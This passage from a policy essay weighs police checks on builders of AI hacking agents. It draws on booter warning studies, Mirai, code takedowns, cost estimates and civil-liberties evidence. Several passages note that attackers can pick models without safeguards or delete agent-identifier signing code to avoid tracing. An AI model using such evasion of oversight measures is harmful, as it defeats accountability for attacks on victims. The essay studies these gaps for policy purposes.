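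Most people in the programme were also unlike the attackers in the ARTEX cases. Of the 1,041 participants, 842 were under 18 and only 56 were 25 or older. Staff told the NCA that people who hack for money need a different approach.

### Adverts, arrests and takedowns compared

The best-known evidence that warnings work comes from a set of Google adverts. From late December 2017 to June 2018, young people in Britain who searched for booters (services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee) saw a National Crime Agency advert explaining that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds.

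Collier and colleagues used decoy servers that looked exploitable to booters to measure attacks. Attacks on both British and American targets were growing in 2017. During the campaign, attacks on American targets kept growing, slightly faster than before, while attacks on British targets stopped growing. They began growing again a few months after the adverts ended.

To compare this with other police actions, they modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for school holidays. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's prediction.

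| Action | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| British warning adverts | Growth stopped, in Britain only | 7 or 8 months |
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section | Down 30 per cent | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests | Down 32 per cent | 10 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai malware, and other police actions | Down 40 per cent | 8 weeks |
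| Police seize the largest booter, Webstresser, and arrest its alleged administrators | Down 21 per cent | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the booter vDOS | Down 24 per cent | 3 weeks |

The adverts worked very well for their price. Collier and colleagues think the adverts corrected a widespread belief among new users that buying an attack is harmless and more or less legal. The researchers found no consistent effect from court cases.

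However, the method starts with drops in attacks and then matches each one to a police action that might explain it. With about a dozen candidate events in under three years, one or two could match by chance. The effect of the action most like an official check is also impossible to assess. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people and interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects, mostly young booter users, but the forum had closed its booter section about five weeks earlier and attacks were already down.

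Police action can also provoke people. After the Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, probably in revenge.

### The Dutch trials

The Dutch police tried letters as well as adverts. In 2021 they wrote to 29 customers of a closed booter, telling them they were on file and would face prosecution next time. The Record's *Dutch police send warning letters to customers of DDoS booter service* quotes the letter's phrase "final warning". Any effect on 29 people would be far too small to notice in national figures.

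The adverts had a proper evaluation. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven campaigns that the Dutch police coordinated in six European countries in 2021 and 2022. They compared the change in attacks in each country with the change in similar countries that had no adverts, which should cancel out anything that affected the whole region. Relative to the comparison countries, attacks fell by 36 per cent in Portugal and rose by 30 per cent during one of the Dutch campaigns. In the other five campaigns the change was too small to distinguish from chance. (In Norway the campaign ended early because Google accused the police of breaking its advertising rules.)

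One weakness is that the data record the victims' locations rather than the attackers'. But the British study had the same weakness, and the Dutch adverts should have worked if the British ones did. Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the original finding may not have been robust, or that the NCA's concurrent visits and workshops explain some of the effect. The second explanation would strengthen the case for official checks, but no study has yet distinguished between the two.

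A larger operation in 2022 and 2023 combined nearly everything the police had tried before. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that police seized 49 booter addresses in December 2022 and 13 more the following May. The NCA also ran fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered, and officers visited a few of those people.

Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, in a median of one day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had hardly any effect. Vu and colleagues did find that some operators quit and that users felt less safe, which was the purpose of the fake sites.

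### Warnings on computers under attack

Researchers have also tried warning hackers during a break-in. In the best-known study, from 2014, David Maimon and colleagues set up 86 computers as bait in one experiment and 502 in another. Some of the computers showed intruders a legal warning and the rest did not. According to Moneva and Leukfeldt's summary of this research, warnings did not reduce the number of first or repeat intrusions, but in two studies the intruders left sooner. Critics object that the experimenters couldn't tell people from automated programs. In a separate experiment, some warnings halved the number of visits to a website offering "barely legal" pornography. The visitors there were ordinary internet users who may still have been undecided.

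An attacker who uses ARTEX may never see a warning banner, because the agents carry out the break-in. The AI model would read the banner, and a model with good safeguards might then stop, but the attacker can choose a model without them.

### The FBI and amateur biologists

The FBI took a friendlier approach to amateur biologists, who experiment at home or in shared community laboratories. Relations had begun badly. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo, New York, called for help when his wife died in her sleep. The police noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

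From about 2009 the FBI tried to get to know the amateurs instead. Each of its field offices has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Agents introduced these coordinators to local laboratories and asked members to call if a person or a request seemed suspicious. In 2012 the FBI held a workshop in California for amateurs from several countries. All of this was voluntary, and nobody had to register.

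There is no public evaluation of the FBI's outreach to amateur biologists. No amateur biologist is known to have carried out an attack, but very few could have, so this is weak evidence that the outreach worked. The outreach did give them someone to call, which most programmers don't have. Some amateurs, particularly in Europe, disliked the idea of watching each other for the FBI.

Voluntary reporting also depends on someone being there to notice. In a 2013 survey by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8 per cent of amateur biologists worked exclusively at home. But a person can write a hacking agent without entering a shared workplace, and the nearest equivalents are security conferences and code-sharing sites. Officials could still reach well-meaning developers there before they publish anything. An official who met someone like ARTEX's developer in June 2026 could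 have suggested releasing detection instructions along with the tool.

### Who learns something from a warning

The British warnings seem to have worked partly by telling people things they didn't know. In Bada and colleagues' survey, nine of 22 people said they had been fairly or very aware of the Computer Misuse Act before the police contacted them, and 16 of 20 said they were after a visit. About half also came to think they were more likely to get caught.

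Someone who uses ARTEX against a bank already knows that this is illegal. A warning could only make that person more afraid of arrest, which is probably not the effect the adverts had. ChaosGPT's user had probably broken no law, so an officer would have had no offence to explain. The people most likely to learn something from a warning are teenagers who download a hacking agent and try it on a stranger's website out of curiosity. There may be a lot of them, and Cyber Choices was designed for people like that.

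Warnings can also go to people with good reasons for what they do. One recipient in the British survey complained that the police hadn't understood that a career in IT requires tools other people might misuse.

### Builders whom the police can't find or visit

Booter customers are unusually easy to find because they open an account and pay for a subscription, so police can look for them in a leaked or seized database. But people who downloaded ARTEX from a public page needed no account with its developer and paid nothing.

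An agency can sometimes identify an anonymous builder by asking the site that hosts the code or video for the account's email address and recent internet addresses, then asking an internet provider which household was using one of those internet addresses at the time. This works on builders who only wanted privacy, but it fails if the builder used a false name and a good VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. People planning a crime have the most reason to do this. ARTEX's developer wrote under a pseudonym, according to Cox, but this is common on GitHub and not a sign of guilt.

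Borders are a bigger obstacle, because police may not visit people at home in another country without its government's consent. They can send an email or ask the local police to visit, and within Europe this works fairly well. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, the FBI concedes that "permissive jurisdictions" often put hackers beyond its immediate reach, so it counts seized servers and money as successes as well as arrests.

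In the booter research by Collier and colleagues, attacks on targets in China showed no response to any of the police actions studied. Booter customers often attack people in their own country, so news of Western arrests and takedowns appears to have had little effect on Chinese users. This matters here because the suspect in the Korean bank attacks was probably in China. An FBI letter is also unlikely to deter Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

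People who run an open-weight model on their own machine are also out of reach, even if they live nearby. Unless they post about what they are doing, the police will probably learn of them only after an attack.

Adverts solve part of this problem because the police don't need to know a person's name to reach them. The police could buy adverts for searches such as "ARTEX download", and anyone who searched would see the warning, including people who planned to run the tool with a local model. The European results are a reason not to expect much from this. But the adverts would cost very little, and the police could test their effect by showing them in some regions and not in others.

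The people who republished ARTEX are easier to contact. Cox reached several of them and asked about requests to take the code down, so a police officer could presumably contact them too. They might learn from a warning that in Britain it can be a crime to supply a hacking tool while believing that somebody will probably misuse it. But at least one had already refused to remove the code. Even if the others agreed, that copy would stay online, and people who had already downloaded the code would still have it.

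### What removing code has achieved

Governments have tried to suppress software and digital files before. In 1991, Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon left the United States, although US law treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages and rebuilt the program from them.

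The US government moved much faster against printable guns. In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed published the files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make with a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down, and it did. By then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and other sites were hosting copies. Later designers used pseudonyms. German police tracked down the designer of a more effective gun, the FGC-9, and searched his home in 2021, the year after its release. He died soon afterwards, and people in several countries have kept making the gun. However, someone with the files still has to print the parts, find ammunition and get the gun to work, while someone with a copy of ARTEX needs only a computer and a model to run it.

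Mirai is the closest precedent because it was attack software. It took over badly protected devices, such as internet cameras, and used them for denial-of-service attacks. In September 2016 its code appeared on HackForums, a large hacking forum. Collier and colleagues report that the author apparently feared arrest and wanted others to have the code too, so that possessing a copy would prove nothing. Three weeks later somebody used a Mirai network to attack the internet company Dyn, and many people lost access to Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. Fear of a police visit seems to have helped spread the code, and a visit to a nervous builder of AI agents might have the same effect.

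The police caught the men responsible for Mirai. In 2018, a US court gave three of them, aged 21 and 22, probation and community service because they had helped investigators. Catching them could not take the code out of circulation, and other criminals have been adapting it ever since.

HackForums is also where an official warning had its clearest success. A week after the attack on Dyn, the forum's owner closed the section where booters advertised, following a phone call from an FBI agent. Attacks fell by 30 per cent for 13 weeks, as the table shows, although the booters were still running and had only become harder to find. One call to the owner of a popular site may have achieved more than dozens of visits to its users.

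For hacking agents, the equivalent would be a call to GitHub. Removing the main copies of ARTEX would not stop Storm-0940, but it might put off someone who searches once and gives up. The developer withdrew the tool in October, and most of the known installations appeared afterwards, which is discouraging. But the withdrawal removed only one copy, just as the tool was becoming famous.

### Identifiers for agents

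Some researchers would rather make agents traceable from the start. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers. These show a website's operator when a user is an AI agent, and they can link the agent to whoever is responsible for it.

Such a system could work much like the certificates that prove a bank's website is genuine. A registrar checks the user's identity and issues a certificate containing a public key, a long number that anyone may see. The agent holds the matching private key and uses it to sign each request it sends. The website receiving a request uses the public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the agent belongs to a registered user, without necessarily revealing the user's name. If the agent causes damage, the police can take the certificate to the registrar and ask who the user is.

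Identifiers would help when an honest person's agent goes wrong, such as when a security tester's agent enters another company's network by mistake. That company could contact the tester within minutes instead of calling the police. A bank could also recognise the testers it had hired.

A hostile builder would leave the identifier out. ARTEX's code is open, so anyone could delete the part that signs requests. Attackers could also steal certificates, as some ARTEX users already steal accounts, or make an agent imitate a person using a web browser. Websites could refuse unsigned requests from software, but they often can't tell software from people. To shut out every unsigned agent, they would have to demand identification from human visitors too.

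Even so, identifiers could help the police if nearly all honest users adopted them, because a missing identifier would then be a clue. Suppose 90 per cent of harmless builders gave their agents identifiers and no dangerous builder did. A builder who didn't use them would then be ten times as likely to be dangerous as a builder picked at random. With the earlier base rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance would be about 1 in 2,000, so nearly all builders who didn't use identifiers would still be harmless.

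### How much work 2,000 checks would be

In the earlier example, 2,000 people declared a harmful aim and 20 of them were dangerous. Cyber Choices received 1,077 referrals in a little over seven years, or about 145 a year. At that rate, it would need nearly 14 years to handle 2,000 people. The FBI is much larger. It opens about 18,000 assessments a year, so 2,000 more would add about 11 per cent.

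Warning letters are far quicker. Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026) quotes Europol, the European Union's police agency, on an operation in which 21 countries sent over 75,000 warning emails and letters to users of booters (DDoS-for-hire services) in April 2026. But the police had already identified those users, and identifying anonymous builders is much of the work of warning them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each check takes 40 hours of staff time, with 10 spent identifying the person and 30 spent studying the agent, making the visit and writing it up. All 2,000 checks would take 80,000 hours, or a year's work for 50 officers. At $75 an hour, each check would cost $3,000 in staff time, which leaves $2,000 of the earlier $5,000 for the burden on the person visited.

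The agency would not reach all 2,000, though. Suppose it can identify 60 per cent of the harmless people but only 30 per cent of the dangerous ones, who hide better, and that 40 per cent of each group live in its own country. It would then visit about 478 people, of whom an average of 2.4, or 1 in 200, would be dangerous. That is half the rate among everyone who declared a harmful aim.

The agency would still have to spend ten hours on each of the 2,000 to find out whom it could visit. In all, the work would take about 34,000 hours and cost about $3.5 million, including the burden on those visited. If one visit in ten works, the agency would stop 0.24 attackers on average, at a cost of about $15 million per attacker. The estimate was $5 million without the problems of anonymity and borders.

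The visits could still be worth the cost. If each dangerous person would otherwise do $100 million of damage, the visits pay for themselves as long as they stop at least 1.5 per cent of the dangerous people they reach, and none of the research on warnings can rule out that success rate. If each would do $1 million of damage, the visits would cost more than they saved even if they stopped every dangerous person they reached.

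## What monitoring costs in civil liberties

The $15 million estimate included $2,000 for the burden on each person the police visited. It left out the burden on people who hear about such visits and drop a lawful project. The $2,000 is an average, so a few innocent people may lose far more. The estimate also assumes that the agency keeps to its original purpose, which agencies with similar powers have often failed to do.

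### What people stopped reading in 2013

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished. It is hard to measure, since nobody records what people decided not to do. The best-known studies use June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US National Security Agency (NSA). One programme, PRISM, obtained data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had begun earlier, but most people had not known about it.

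Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked at 48 Wikipedia articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The topics came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Penney fitted one straight line to the monthly page views before the disclosures and another to those afterwards, using the equation

views = b₀ + b₁ × (months since the start) + b₂ × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures).

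Here b₂ is the sudden change in views in June 2013 and b₃ is the change in the monthly trend. Both were negative. Views immediately fell by almost 25 per cent, and the trend went from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of 26,000. These figures exclude the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza.

Traffic to all of English Wikipedia also fell by 15 per cent that month, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to the disclosures. Articles on infrastructure, such as the one on bridges, lost 2 per cent of their traffic. Articles on security agencies lost 19 per cent in one version of the comparison, but their traffic varied so much that this could be chance.

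The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but points out that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift might explain a gradual decline in the counted views, but it doesn't explain a sudden drop well.

*Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) raises a more serious objection. Salzberg is a statistician whom the Justice Department hired after Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA and used Penney's work as evidence. Views of the 48 articles peaked in April 2013, possibly because of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. Penney's method assumes a single break in June, so it could count a fall that began earlier as an effect of the disclosures. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data up to 2018. The Justice Department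 was defending the NSA, but readers can check the April peak in Penney's own graphs.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) compared Google searches in 11 countries before and after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about US government surveillance. Nearly 6,000 people each rated one of 282 search terms for how likely it was to get them into trouble, including with the US government. After the disclosures, searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by roughly 10 per cent. There was no fall when the same test was run as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, so the time of year doesn't explain the drop.

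Tucker had earlier put the fall in American searches at about 5 per cent, in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). She had expected no effect, while Marthews, who runs a privacy advocacy group, had expected one. Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody can say how many searches were lost. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, accepts that there was a small change but calls the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

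I think the two studies make a modest chilling effect likely, but its duration is unclear. They concern secret surveillance of everybody, whereas an official check is open and aimed at one person. In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker illustrate the difference with a driver who panics at the sight of a police car but hardly reacts to mass surveillance. A visit would probably frighten its recipient much more than PRISM frightened the average Wikipedia reader. Other builders would have little to fear if they believed the police visited only people who announced harmful aims.

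Suppose they didn't believe it, and one in ten of the million builders in the earlier example dropped a lawful project worth $100. The loss would be $10 million, the same as the cost of checking 2,000 people at $5,000 each.

### Researchers who kept quiet

The evidence on programmers is mostly anecdotal and about legal threats rather than monitoring. In 2001 Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, withdrew a paper on flaws in music copy protection after the recording industry hinted at a lawsuit, though he presented it a few months later. That July the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, over software that removed the protection from Adobe's e-books. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, then said he had broken an Intel system for encrypting video but wouldn't publish the details because he feared prosecution when he visited the United States.

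Companies can't fix flaws that researchers are afraid to report. Ferguson was also the kind of person defenders want to hear from, since a criminal would not have announced the flaw.

Writers have reported similar caution. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, in which 28 per cent of respondents said they had censored themselves because of the Snowden disclosures. Members who felt strongly about surveillance were probably more likely to answer.

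### Four years over $256 worth of bacteria

The FBI's 2004 bioterrorism investigation of Steve Kurtz, a Buffalo artist, shows what can happen to an innocent person. Kurtz taught at the University at Buffalo and had co-founded the Critical Art Ensemble. His wife had died at home of heart failure (Beebe and Herbeck, *UB art professor Steven Kurtz cleared of federal charges*, 2008). Agents in protective suits searched the house and took his computers and books. State health officials soon declared the house safe.

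According to CAA News Today's *Charges Against Steve Kurtz Dismissed* (2008), the bacteria cost $256 and were meant for an educational exhibition about biotechnology. Kurtz got them from Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh. The four fraud charges that followed in June 2004 carried a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison.

Opinio Juris' *The Collapse of the “Bioterror” Case Against Dr. Steven Kurtz* (2008) reports that Ferrell was about to have his second stem-cell transplant in seven years when prosecutors indicted him. He had three strokes during the proceedings, one of them major, and pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour instead of facing a long trial. Kurtz refused any deal. In April 2008 Judge Richard Arcara dismissed the indictment as "insufficient on its face". Kurtz would have committed no crime even if he had done everything prosecutors alleged, as eipcp's *Artist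 cleared of all charges in precedent-setting case* (2008) explains. The government did not appeal.

Testing the bacteria after an unexpected death was reasonable, and the results quickly ruled out a weapon. Most of the harm came afterwards, when the authorities kept looking for an offence. The same could happen to someone who builds AI agents. An officer who finds no planned attack might notice that the builder once tested a tool on a website without permission, and report it to a prosecutor.

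The FBI also spent years investigating the wrong man in the anthrax case. Before it focused on Bruce Ivins, it openly followed Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same army laboratory. The attorney general called Hatfill a "person of interest" in 2002, and he lost his job. In 2008 the government agreed to settle with him for $5.8 million.

Such ordeals are rare, but they can account for much of the average cost of a check. If one check in 500 led to an ordeal that cost its victim $1 million, the average would rise by $2,000, which would double the earlier allowance for the person's burden.

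### Peace groups in terrorism files

In September 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the department, reported on inquiries the FBI made between 2001 and 2006 into five advocacy groups and one individual. The groups included Greenpeace USA, the animal rights group PETA, the pacifist Catholic Worker and the Thomas Merton Center, a peace group in Pittsburgh (Washington Times, 2010).

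The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had chosen the groups because of their political views, but did criticise the investigations. According to Georgetown Law's *DOJ Inspector General’s Report*, some had a weak factual basis or went on too long, some concerned possible state crimes, which were outside the FBI's jurisdiction, and the bureau kept information it should not have. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had obtained some of the original evidence by requesting FBI records. According to its *FBI Improperly Spied On Activists, Says Justice Department Inspector General*, agents classified nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism, which put activists on terrorist watch lists.

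The review covered a peace rally in Pittsburgh in November 2002, which an agent attended on what was essentially a make-work assignment for a slow day. When this became public, the FBI said it had been looking for people connected with a terrorism investigation. Its director, Robert Mueller, repeated the claim to Congress, and the inspector general found it was wrong. Global Issues' *FBI Chastised for Spying on Activists* (2010) quotes the review's description of the bureau's "false and misleading statements to the public and to Congress".

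The review is good evidence that government agents can end up watching peaceful people even when no one plans to suppress dissent. A new office for monitoring AI builders could do the same when it has little other work.

### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

PRISM operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This collection includes messages Americans send to those foreigners. FBI agents may search the data for an American's name only if they can reasonably expect to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

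In May 2023 the government released an opinion by the court that oversees the programme. It describes searches for 133 people arrested during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and for over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Only eight of the names and other identifiers in the donor search were linked closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search. Press reports based on the opinion put the total at more than 278,000 improper searches.

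The FBI had already changed its system by then. Previously, a routine search included the Section 702 data unless the agent excluded it. Now agents have to choose to include it, write down a reason, and get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year. Over half of the earlier figure came from one investigation into attempts to hack critical infrastructure, but the fall is large even without it. Much of the misuse may have come from a badly chosen default setting.

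### Domestic terrorism directives since 2025

On 25 September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum on domestic terrorism and political violence, known as NSPM-7. In December, Attorney General Pam Bondi issued a memo to carry it out, which directed prosecutors towards antifascism. *Enemies of the State* (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Free Press, acknowledges that NSPM-7 created no new powers. But it says the Department of Homeland Security has watched and investigated people for protesting, handing out leaflets about basic rights, and texting each other about the whereabouts of immigration officers.

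Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* describes a national centre that the FBI has staffed with people from other agencies, including the IRS. The same outlet's *NSPM-7 Directed Trump’s DOJ to Target Left-Leaning Ideology* reports that the Justice Department has been pursuing people for what they do online. Techdirt's *Trump Admin’s Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (2026) calls the NSPM-7 memorandum "the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions".

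These are all critics' accounts, and some of the prosecutions involve violence. The Prairieland case in Texas, which Jindia and Benavidez treat as a model for later prosecutions, followed the shooting of a police officer outside an immigration detention centre.

The cases above concern immigration and left-wing politics, so they are not evidence that agencies watch people for criticising AI. But a programme for monitoring builders could easily include such critics. Someone who publishes an alarming agent to show that AI is dangerous, as ChaosGPT's user may have done, is both a builder and a protester.

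Reforms have not reliably lasted either. *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026), a briefing by Defending Rights & Dissent, which campaigns against political surveillance, recounts how the attorney general disbanded the FBI's intelligence division in 1924. The bureau was doing domestic intelligence again by the late 1930s, and later spied on Martin Luther King. Congress exposed this in the 1970s and the government tightened the rules, but in the 1980s the FBI investigated opponents of US military aid to El Salvador as international terrorists.

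### Could limited checks protect liberty?

Supporters of monitoring can reply that most of this has little to do with their proposal. An officer who reads a public post and sends a letter doesn't open anyone's messages. The groups in the 2010 review had not announced plans to hurt anybody, and a rule ending the matter once the bacteria proved harmless would have spared Kurtz four years of trouble.

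They can also argue that a catastrophe would bring much harsher surveillance. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and only one senator voted against it. Frightened voters might accept something like Bostrom's preventive policing, which would be far more intrusive than a letter.

Suppose the harsher surveillance would reduce liberty 1,000 times as much as the checks do. The checks would then protect liberty overall if they lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. In the earlier estimate, they stopped 0.24 attackers on average. If one attacker in 100 would have caused such a catastrophe, the checks lower the chance by about 0.24 points and protect liberty overall. If only one in 1,000 would have, they lower it by about 0.024 points and reduce liberty overall.

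Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The argument is also weaker if the attacker never announced anything, because harsher surveillance would follow anyway, and an existing office for monitoring builders would make that surveillance easier to introduce.

Polls suggest that Americans will accept some loss of privacy for security, within limits. In a June 2013 poll by Pew and the Washington Post, 62 per cent said it was more important to investigate possible terrorist threats, even at the expense of privacy, while 34 per cent said it was more important not to intrude. Support for the government's actual data-collection programmes was lower. Marthews and Tucker cite Pew polls in which 50 per cent approved of the programmes and 44 per cent disapproved in July 2013, and disapproval had risen to 53 per cent by January 2014. These polls are old, and they asked about mass data collection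 rather than visits to people who announce harmful aims.

### Which safeguards would help

A written threshold would let officers start a check only on the basis of a builder's own public statements. The FBI had written rules during the years the 2010 review covered, but agents sometimes opened cases on little more than speculation. A threshold would work better if someone outside the team had to approve the officer's reasons, as lawyers now do for large batches of Section 702 searches.

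If a check finds nothing, the agency could also delete its file after, say, a year. This would deal with the inspector general's complaint about information the FBI had wrongly kept, provided that other agencies deleted their copies too. But deletion could hide a pattern. The Southport attacker was referred to prevention programmes three times, and an officer who saw only the third referral would have been less worried than one who saw all three. The agency could keep the name, date and outcome for longer and let officers see them only when a new report comes in.

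Outside auditors could read a sample of the files, including the many that led nowhere. The 2010 review shows that this can be useful, but it came out four years after the period it covered, so regular audits would be better. Auditors also need protection from the government they audit. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, though not the Justice Department's. He also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had examined Section 702. That left the board with too few members to function normally.

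An agency could publish, at almost no cost, yearly counts of the builders it had checked, the builders it had visited, and the cases that had led to an investigation or a charge. If the number of checks rose from 2,000 to 50,000, the public could see that the programme had changed. The counts would not show whether officers had picked people for their politics, so auditors would still have to read the files.

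American courts are reluctant to hear complaints about surveillance, which makes a route of appeal harder to provide. As Penney explains, the Supreme Court ruled in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people could not sue the army merely because its intelligence-gathering made them afraid to speak. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their communications. The Wikipedia lawsuit that led to the argument between Penney and Salzberg also failed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023.

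A person who receives a letter or a visit knows about the monitoring and could complain to an independent office with the power to correct or delete the file. Someone under covert surveillance usually can't complain, because they don't know about it. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal partly addresses this by hearing complaints from people who suspect, but cannot prove, that an agency is watching them.

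Technical methods can limit what an agency learns from a company. Suppose the police have a list of email addresses that ARTEX attackers have used, and want to know which of them belong to an AI company's customers. The police don't want to reveal the list, and the company doesn't want to hand over its customer records. A technique called private set intersection lets them find the matches without either:

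1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each address into a number h.
2. The police raise each of their numbers to a secret power a and send the results to the company.
3. The company raises these to its own secret power b and returns them in the same order. It also raises its customers' numbers to the power b and sends those.
4. The police raise the customers' numbers to the power a and look for values that appear in both sets.

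An address on both lists produces the same value, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. The police learn which of their addresses match and how many customers the company has, but not who the other customers are.

Private set intersection would be good for tracing known attackers, but it can't find a builder who has never attacked anyone, since there is no address to match. It also doesn't show why an address is on the list, so an agency could add a protester's address to its list of attackers and the company would have no way of noticing. Critics raised a similar objection in 2021, when Apple proposed a related system to detect known images of child abuse in users' photo collections. They said governments could demand that it search for other images too, and Apple dropped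 the plan the following year.
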